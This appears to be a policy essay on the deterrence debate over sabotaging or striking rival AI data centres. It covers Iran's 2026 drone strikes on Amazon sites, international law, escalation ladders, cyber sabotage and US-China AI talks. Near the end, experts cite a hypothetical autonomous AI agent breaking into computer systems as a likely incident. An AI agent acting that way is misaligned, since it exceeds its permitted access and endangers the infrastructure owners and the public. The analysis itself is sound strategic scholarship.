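A $41 billion campus is a small part of American investment. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet expect to invest more than $800 billion in 2026. One campus is about 5% of that, or 19 days of their spending, and roughly 0.13% of annual American GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh expects American companies to complete 183 GW of data centres by 2032, and 1 GW would be about half a percent of that.

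China would find the same loss harder to absorb. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers on its list, and China about 15%. The list covered only a fraction of the world's machines, so these shares are rough. If they are close, a campus of a given size would be about five times as large a share of China's capacity as of America's. American export controls would also make it harder for China to replace the most advanced chips.

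Half a percent of national capacity could be most of the capacity behind the one project that a rival fears. Chips exchange data constantly during training, which works best when they are close together, so a developer may train its most capable system at one site or a few. Delaney describes computing power for AI as very centralised at present.

The economic harm could also spread beyond the owner. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the American AI buildout needs investment averaging 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the railways or electrification took. Technology companies increasingly finance it through leases, project debt and private loans. If a missile destroyed one campus, lenders and insurers would share the loss, and investors might value other campuses less if they looked equally exposed.

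Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) estimates that replacing transformers and cooling systems alone takes months at least. A bank can move its records to another data centre in the meantime, but an AI developer a few months ahead of its rivals might lose its entire lead, and rebuilding the campus would not restore it.

A finished data centre typically employs at most a few hundred people, so a strike on one would put few at risk, but a campus under construction can have thousands of workers on site. A strike in northern Virginia, which has the largest concentration of American data centres, could also look like an attack on nearby Washington, just as the strike on Nur Khan looked like an attack on the capital to people in Islamabad. Many newer AI campuses are in more remote places.

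An attack that killed few people might cause less public anger, especially since many Americans dislike data centres. IBTimes UK reports that voters favoured restrictions on them in 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November 2026. When Iran threatened American data centres that month, some social media users jokingly suggested the ones in their own towns. But opposing the construction of a data centre nearby is very different from accepting a foreign missile strike on one, and few of the people joking can have expected a strike.

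### Military use and nuclear command

The American armed forces already use commercial AI in war. According to Dawn, US Central Command carried out 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of its attack on Iran in February 2026, using AI systems that turned satellite images and intercepted messages into recommended targets. These systems included Anthropic's model Claude. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that the military runs Claude on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, for some intelligence work.

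A campus does not become a military site just because armed forces use a model that was trained there. A finished model can run in many other places, so an attack on the training campus might leave every copy in military use untouched, and would mainly delay the next model. To disrupt a current operation, an attacker would need to find the servers running the model for it, and armed forces do not usually say where those are.

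There is no publicly documented link between a commercial AI cluster and the command of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the head of US Strategic Command had said the month before that AI could help commanders process information. If a government came to rely on a commercial cluster for nuclear warning or communications, the cluster would become a case of entanglement, and a rival might not know about its nuclear role.

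A cluster could also be entangled with nuclear forces through its location. Cheyenne, Wyoming, has Microsoft data centres, and a nuclear missile force has its headquarters on the edge of the city. American commanders who saw missiles heading for Cheyenne would have to consider that the nuclear force might be the target.

### Commercial, military and decisive sites

Arguments about attacking data centres often merge three cases. The first is the ordinary commercial data centre, where companies keep records and run shops, banks and websites. Losing one costs money and may interrupt services that people need, but other sites can usually take over. The Yandex data centres that Ukraine hit mostly fit this description.

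Other sites serve the armed forces as well. Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) argues that AI infrastructure is a target to worry about because American and allied military decisions increasingly depend on it. That is a good reason to expect attacks in wartime, but it doesn't show that each large campus matters to a war. Armies also depend on telephone exchanges and power stations, and in most cases they could cope with losing a single one. An attack on a site with an important military task would be more dangerous, especially in peacetime, when it could look like preparation for a larger attack.

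The most important case is a site where a government thinks a rival is about to gain a lasting lead. Delaney uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a position in which one state greatly outmatches all its competitors militarily. He stresses that no single level of AI capability creates this advantage, because it depends on the size of the gap. A developer could also add chips gradually, giving a rival no obvious moment to intervene. A commercial campus might therefore come to provide a decisive advantage without any visible change to its buildings.

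| | Commercial site | Site that also serves the armed forces | Site thought to be decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main loss to the owner | Revenue, services and data | Some military capacity as well | Its future position among the great powers |
| Could other sites replace it? | Usually | Partly, if the work has backups | Perhaps not before a rival catches up |
| Reason for a rival to attack | Economic pressure | An advantage in a current or expected war | Fear of lasting domination |
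| Known attack | Yandex, 2026 | Amazon in Bahrain, by Iran's account | None |

Whether a site is decisive depends on what governments believe, and they can disagree. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence. If China's leaders thought an American campus was an overpriced commercial venture, they would have little reason to bomb it. If they thought it was decisive and American leaders did not, the United States might at first respond as it would to the loss of any expensive factory. But American leaders would infer from the attack that China thought the project worth the risk of war, and they might then value it more highly.

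A gigawatt AI campus costs about as much as a major refinery or more, which makes it a strategic homeland asset rather than a peripheral target. The United States could probably absorb the loss of one that did ordinary commercial work. A campus that both governments considered decisive would matter far more than a refinery, because losing it could leave a state permanently weaker than its rival, not just poorer for a while.

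### How governments classify data centres

The United Kingdom has given data centres the clearest status. In September 2024 it designated them critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water, and set up a government team to watch for threats and coordinate the response to incidents.

The United States defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The official list, which dates from 2013, has sixteen sectors. Most data centres fall under information technology or communications rather than having a sector of their own.

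China's 2021 regulations protect "critical information infrastructure" in fields such as telecommunications, energy, finance and defence industry, where damage or a data leak could seriously endanger national security, the economy or the public interest. The regulations don't name data centres as a class. The authorities for each field decide which systems qualify and notify the operators, but don't publish a full list. India's legal definition also depends on a "debilitating impact", as Gowri R (2026) explains in *Growing Threats to Dual-use Critical Information Communication Technology (ICT) Infrastructure*.

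These rules mostly cover how owners and officials should protect sites. In Britain, a data centre that stores payroll records has the same status as one that trains advanced AI models. The rules don't commit a government to retaliate, but a designation could make it easier for a government to present an attack on a private company's building as an attack on the nation.

### When is a data centre a military objective?

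The main test for whether an object is a military objective is in Article 52(2) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Gowri R applies this test to data centres with both civilian and military users and concludes that an attacker may lawfully target them only when they meet both conditions.

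A data centre that runs a targeting system during a war could meet both conditions. A centre that belongs to a company with military contracts would not, unless that site itself was contributing. If the military work had already moved elsewhere, destroying the building might bring no definite advantage. Even against a lawful target, the attacker must take precautions and not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage it expects. Lawyers disagree about how far lost data or a banking outage counts as civilian harm.

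The United States has not joined the protocol. It uses a similar definition but interprets it more broadly, to include some economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports. Many other governments and lawyers reject this reading. An enemy that adopted it could argue that a profitable AI campus was helping to pay for an American war.

A site thought to be decisive is the hardest to fit into the test. "Purpose" covers intended future use, so a cluster built to produce weapons for a war already under way might qualify. A fear that a general-purpose system might one day give a rival an advantage is a much weaker justification. In peacetime, the attacker would also have to justify using force at all, which the United Nations Charter allows only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Training an AI system is not an attack, so a preventive strike of the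 kind MAIM relies on would probably be unlawful, even if the campus would be a lawful target in wartime.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war with Iran, what Amazon called "objects" struck one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Amazon later said drones had directly hit two of its sites in the Emirates, and a strike nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain.

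Amazon divides each cloud region into at least three zones, which have separate buildings, power and cooling but lie within 100 kilometres of each other. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* explains that a region can survive the loss of one zone. The Emirates region lost two of its three zones, and Bahrain lost one. The outages disrupted several large banks, payment companies and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery service. They caused no worldwide failure, as WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) points out.

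The damage came from fire, power failure and the water used to fight the fires, as well as from the drones themselves. According to Centrum.cz, which cites an internal Amazon document obtained by Business Insider, 14 racks of servers were out of service in the worst-hit building in Dubai and the strike had affected another five. These figures are second-hand and call for caution, but if they are right, a hit on a small part of one building helped to disable much of a region.

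Bahrain lost a second zone in April. On 2 April Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's centre there in retaliation for the assassination of Iranians, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). In July they again claimed to have destroyed Amazon's facilities there, this time with cruise missiles, according to Euronews' *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The July claim is unconfirmed, and there was no visible effect on services because Amazon had already moved its customers elsewhere.

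On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not restore its Bahrain region or one zone in the Emirates. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* quotes the company saying the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Most customers had moved in time, but data stored only in the lost zones was gone. Amazon was replacing equipment in the Emirates and promised to give its next report on Bahrain in early 2027.

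Iran justified the attacks by pointing to military use. Its Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was meant to identify the centres' role in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Amazon declined to comment, and Fortune reports that nobody knows whether the strikes affected American military work. An Air Force contractor cited by Tom's Hardware said sensitive government work stays in facilities on American soil, though contractors' and other non-operational data may have been affected. If the contractor is right, the Gulf strikes probably did little military damage, and an attack inside the United States would be more likely to disrupt military work.

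On 31 March the Guards threatened 18 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* reports that they called technology and AI companies "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", told employees to leave their workplaces and set a deadline of the following evening. The White House replied that American forces were prepared to curtail any attack, according to Polskie Radio's *White House says U.S. military ready to counter Iran* (2026). The United States was already bombing Iran, and no American strike is known to have responded specifically to the damage at Amazon. In July the US government eased exports of advanced chips to G42 and to American companies in the Emirates, which suggests that the attacks had not deterred it from building there.

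Iran's threats soon extended to larger AI projects. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that in early April a Guards officer threatened the "complete and utter annihilation" of Stargate UAE if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned Gulf governments and investors not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that help Iran's enemies. When Mohsen Rezaei made his threat in November, he claimed such attacks could cause an economic crisis worse than that of 1929. *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) finds no evidence for this and notes that the United States should have about half of the world's data centre market by 2030.

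By late October none of this had stopped construction in the Gulf, where more than $100 billion of major AI projects were under way. EnterpriseAM reports that Stargate UAE was still expected to open its first 200 MW before the end of the year. But the UAE was considering spreading the rest of the planned 5 GW campus across the country.

### Why the Gulf is a poor test of a nuclear power's tolerance

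Iran showed that a state at war will attack data centres and that drones can put them out of service for months. The American response is weak evidence of what the United States would do if its own territory were attacked, because the data centres belonged to Amazon but stood in the Emirates and Bahrain. The United States could also bomb Iran without fearing nuclear retaliation, and had started doing so before the first drone hit a data centre.

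The loss was small by the standards of an AI cluster. The two damaged regions make up about 5% of Amazon's 39 cloud regions, and probably less of its computing power. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company plans to invest $220 billion in 2026. There is no sign that anyone was training a decisive AI system in the damaged buildings. Iran says they mattered because they supported a current war, which is not the reason MAIM gives for attacking a cluster.

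The United States and Israel also attacked computing sites during the war in Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. Gowri R lists an AI research facility at Sharif University in Tehran and a bank's digital security centre that handled the Guards' salaries. Ukraine's attacks on Yandex data centres are a closer precedent because the sites were on a nuclear power's own soil, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and the sites were mainly commercial. No nuclear-armed state is known to have attacked a data centre on the territory of another.

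## Could a strike on AI clusters be made to resemble the clashes that stayed limited?

An attacker can't make a decisive AI cluster matter less to its owner, but it can choose how much to damage, what methods to use and what to announce beforehand. The owner can choose where to build. Defenders of MAIM think such choices could keep an attack from growing into a war, but critics doubt it.

### Self-defence or aggression?

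Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, so that sabotaging it would be self-defence. They were answering a RAND Corporation commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, in which Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to adapt to strategic realities, since mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They think that once security officials understand what is at stake, a state will easily convince its own public and other governments that disrupting a rival's project is justified.

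Delaney agrees that strategic thinking can change this fast but thinks it might not change in time. Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that governments now treat training an AI system as legitimate and firing missiles at a data centre as far outside acceptable conduct. They argue that MAIM could work only if governments came to see a large training run, rather than the strike, as the act of war.

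The comparison with 1930 also leaves out how the norm changed. By the time anyone relied on mutual assured destruction, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do. Nobody has seen a superintelligence win a war, and a first demonstration might come too late for the losing side to respond. The United States would also have to accept any new norm, because whether the fighting spread would depend on its response. China might convince its own public and its friends that it had acted in self-defence, but American leaders who thought of the cluster as a commercial project would see an unprovoked attack on their territory.

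Rehman and colleagues also worry that a state might misjudge its rival's progress and attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen but blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. A frightened government could indeed attack without any doctrine, but a norm that made justified attacks easier would also make mistaken ones easier, unless governments became better at judging each other's projects.

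Delaney puts the chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, will slow American AI development at about 25%, but this estimate depends heavily on the milder methods. It includes a 60% chance that China would act by some means, and he gives no separate figure for missiles. If he had instead used a 10% chance of a missile strike, for instance, the estimate would have been about 4%. He also treats the steps of his estimate as largely independent, although he notes that China would be less likely to act if it expected a fierce response. He thinks attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, but the strike would then be part of an existing war.

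### Clusters far from cities

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend building large data centres in remote places, so that an attack on one would not endanger a city. They borrow the idea from the Cold War principle of "city avoidance". Delaney suggests that a government that favours MAIM should also keep the sites away from critical military and civilian infrastructure.

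Building clusters in remote areas would reduce deaths, and so public anger, and would keep a strike from crossing the threshold of mass civilian killing, but it would not reduce the owner's fear of falling behind permanently. In the earlier model, the victim of a strike on a decisive site faced a future loss (*F*) of 180 and political damage from not replying (*A*) of 20, and would accept up to a 20% risk of nuclear war to retaliate. If the same strike killed thousands in a city, *A* might be 100 and the limit 28%. Moving the cluster to the desert would lower the limit to 20%, still ten times the limit for an air base.

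An attack far from the capital is also harder to mistake for an attempt to kill the country's leaders. But empty land can hold missile silos, as parts of the American Great Plains do, and misreading an incoming missile is most dangerous when the missile is heading towards nuclear forces. A rival may also be more willing to attack a remote site if it expects only a mild response.

### Small strikes and short delays

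A strike on one building would most resemble the earlier clashes. The victim could retaliate with similarly modest harm, and it would have reason to hold back because most of its computing power would survive and could still be lost. Suppose the strike inflicted only a tenth of the future loss, so that *F* was 18. The victim would then accept a risk of 3.8% instead of 20%. In the earlier model, the attacker would accept a 20% risk of nuclear war to stop its rival from dominating it. But this smaller strike would bring only a tenth of that benefit, so the attacker would accept only a 2% risk.

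A simulation published in 2026 suggests that even quite large attacks on computing power would only briefly delay the United States or China in developing superintelligence. It starts from a forecast of each country's computing power, in which China's share of the world total falls from about 14% to 9% by the time of an attack. It also accounts for how more computing power speeds up research into better algorithms, which reduce the computing power that a given system needs. The simulation then removes part of one country's capacity and compares the dates at which that country would develop superintelligence with and without the loss.

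Destroying as much as 90% of a country's AI computing power in a single attack does little to delay superintelligence, because on current trends the country adds more capacity each year than the year before. Longer delays require attacks on chip production as well, or repeated attacks on new data centres as they open. In every scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by at most three years. Overall, the delays range from roughly one to five years, and a delay of several years would require hitting at least several dozen targets.

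These results rest on strong assumptions. The simulation assumes that the victim keeps building at the planned pace, although investors and insurers might refuse to pay for sites that a foreign power had just bombed. In some versions the government gives its leading developer 90% of the surviving capacity, which can cancel most of the delay. The simulation covers only attacks on computing power, and nobody can forecast algorithmic progress well, so the exact number of years deserves little weight. The general finding that a fast-growing industry replaces what it loses, and that a frightened government can concentrate the remaining capacity in one developer, is more believable.

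An attack on several dozen strategic sites in a rival's homeland would look very different from the clashes that stayed limited. India hit nine sites on the first night of the May 2025 conflict, all of which it linked to militants. An attack several times that size, aimed at the centre of a rival's economy, could look like the start of a general war. If the rival were Russia, the attack might meet Russia's written condition for nuclear use that covers massive air and missile attacks, whatever the missiles were aimed at.

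Repeated attacks would delay a project for longer but also give the war more time to escalate. If each month carried an independent 1% chance of nuclear war, the risk over two years would be about 21%, just above what the attacker in the model would accept in return for complete success.

Leaders are most likely to feel justified in attacking when only a very large attack would work. An early attack would need to hit fewer targets, but leaders would then have little evidence that the rival's project was dangerous. By the time they had good evidence, the rival would already have installed most of the chips it needed.

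Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that a few years might be enough. They expect MAIM only to delay superintelligence until states can build a more stable arrangement with inspections. Three years would help if both sides spent them negotiating. But a state that had just lost dozens of sites would have a strong reason to move its main project into hardened buildings under military control, and it would probably be less willing to let the attacker's inspectors in.

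A smaller strike would therefore put less pressure on the victim to inflict equal harm in return and give it less reason to fear lasting decline, but mostly because the strike would not achieve what the attacker wanted. Even one missile would cross the threshold between sabotage and open attack.

### Cyberattacks and deniable sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer cyberattacks to missiles for disabling a dangerous project. Hacking is the most promising way to limit an attack, because states already tolerate a good deal of it. In the experiments by Kreps and Schneider, Americans were also less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. A cyberattack can stop a training run without killing anyone, and the victim's government may be able to keep it secret.

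Secrecy lets the victim avoid retaliating by denying that an attack took place. Pakistan did this in 2016, when it denied that Indian troops had raided its side of the line of control and so had nothing to avenge. Doubt about who was responsible can also discourage retaliation. If American officials were only 60% sure that China had sabotaged a decisive cluster, retaliating against China would prevent at most 60% of the future loss on average, and the highest risk they would accept in retaliating would fall from 20% to 12.8%.

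But doubt can also lead a government to blame the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make this more likely, because it could imitate another state's coding style and methods. They also point out that China would run some nuclear risk even without firing a missile, because the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. That risk would be small if China sabotaged only one AI project, but its leaders might still prefer to risk American domination.

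Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American threat to argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines. Nobody knows how bad a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has yet taken down the power grid. This is weak evidence that the threat worked, since rivals may have had no reason to try. If the threat did work, that is a problem for MAIM, because a similarly vague threat could protect an AI cluster too.

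Deniability also conflicts with the purpose of deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't need attribution, because a developer that expects sabotage may slow down no matter who is responsible. But they also want to use early, mild attacks to warn the rival that it has crossed a line. A developer whose training run fails for no obvious reason may simply fix the fault and start again. To know which activity to stop, it has to know that someone objected, and preferably who did.

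Covert methods therefore avoid crossing an obvious threshold and make it easier for the victim not to respond. The victim would still fear lasting decline if the sabotage succeeded, and it could still misread an intrusion. If the attacked systems also served nuclear forces, it would hardly matter that the weapon was software.

Cyberattacks can also remain a substitute for missiles only if AI projects stay vulnerable to them. Delaney therefore suggests that governments that favour MAIM should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. But few governments would agree to leave their most valuable AI systems exposed to foreign hackers, who could steal the systems as well as sabotage them.

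### Announcing an escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to say in advance which steps they would take, from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and possibly physical strikes. A rival that suffered a cyberattack would then be less likely to mistake it for the start of an invasion. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should link the more severe steps to especially dangerous activities, above all "intelligence recursion", meaning fully automated AI research.

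An announced escalation ladder, if the rival believed it, would make it easier to judge what an attacker wants. It could also create new stopping points, such as "cyberattacks but no missiles", which is as easy to recognise as the limit on poison gas in the Second World War.

But the rival also has to know what would trigger each step of the ladder. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI development has no unmistakable event like a nuclear launch, so a developer can make a series of small advances, none of which seems worth a war. The state making the threat also has to detect those advances, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to escalate step by step. Hendrycks and Khoja answer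 that most projections allow months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier red line. That is reasonable if the projections are right, but a state that enforced an earlier line would have less proof that the activity was dangerous.

The ladder could also make a cautious rival look aggressive. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state protects its project against sabotage and refuses to negotiate, others will have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. But a state that only feared an attack would protect its project too. In the autumn of 1969, China evacuated cities and put its nuclear forces on alert after Soviet hints of an attack that Moscow may never have intended. If Moscow had taken these precautions as proof of hostility, the crisis might have ended much worse.

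Publishing a ladder would also make it embarrassing to back down. Delaney notes that the United States could respond by publicly committing to severe retaliation. Restraint would then do each government more political damage, which raises *A* in the model. The United States would also still have lost the cluster, however clearly China had announced the strike.

### Agreeing what may be disrupted

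Hendrycks and colleagues also propose separating destabilising AI projects from acceptable uses, using inspections to tell them apart. States might agree, for instance, to spare data centres that run consumer services or admit inspectors, and to treat only secret, fully automated research projects as open to disruption.

Such a rule would protect most data centres and give an attacker an obvious place to stop. A strike on a listed kind of project would also look less like the start of a campaign against the whole economy. But the same chips can serve customers in the morning and do AI research in the afternoon, and satellite images can't show which they are doing, so the rule would depend on inspectors whom both sides trusted.

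Inspections might also reduce the fear of lasting decline, which the other proposals barely address. If they kept either state from gaining a decisive lead, attacking a cluster, or retaliating for such an attack, would not be worth the risk of nuclear war. But the agreement would then be preventing strikes rather than limiting them. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would lead wary states to accept inspections. Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND critique, would rather begin with mutual restraint and assurances. Under either approach, a state that expects to win the race has little reason to let inspectors slow it down.

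Frelinger and Mueller would reduce the value of each target in another way. Their "AGI Rideout" strategy makes the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that American progress could continue through a disruption. If no single site were decisive, losing one would create much less fear of decline, and a rival would have less reason to attack it. MAIM's threat, by contrast, works only while AI projects remain easy to disable. But while the work is being spread out, a rival might attack before it loses the chance to stop the project.

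### What the US–China channel covers

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but nothing they have published deals with attacks on AI facilities. On 25 September 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence", President Trump's name for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China announced the same two measures the next day, using the term "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes passages from both governments, and none of them mention sabotage or strikes on data centres.

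Experts expect the channel to cover misbehaviour by AI systems. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests an alert might follow if an autonomous AI agent broke into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson also includes deliberate attacks that use AI. A missile strike on an AI cluster would fit none of these descriptions, though a cyberattack on one might fit Sisson's if the attacker used AI.

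As Trump and Xi prepared for their November meeting in Shenzhen, the US and Chinese governments had still not said publicly what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

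The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, after the meeting on 19 November, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but leaves out the military detail. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Even if both governments keep to it, it would not protect a data centre, because a person can order a strike on one.

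The channel could still help if a cluster failed suddenly, because its owner could ask whether the other side was responsible before deciding how to respond. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche as saying that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure by accident, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A working channel would make such an assurance easier to send, though a state that had carried out the attack deliberately could send the same one.

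The two countries seem far from agreeing on a rule about which AI facilities they may disrupt. Chan thinks any kind of arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Even the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan, which covered only nuclear installations, came after Pakistan had feared an attack on its enrichment plant for several years.
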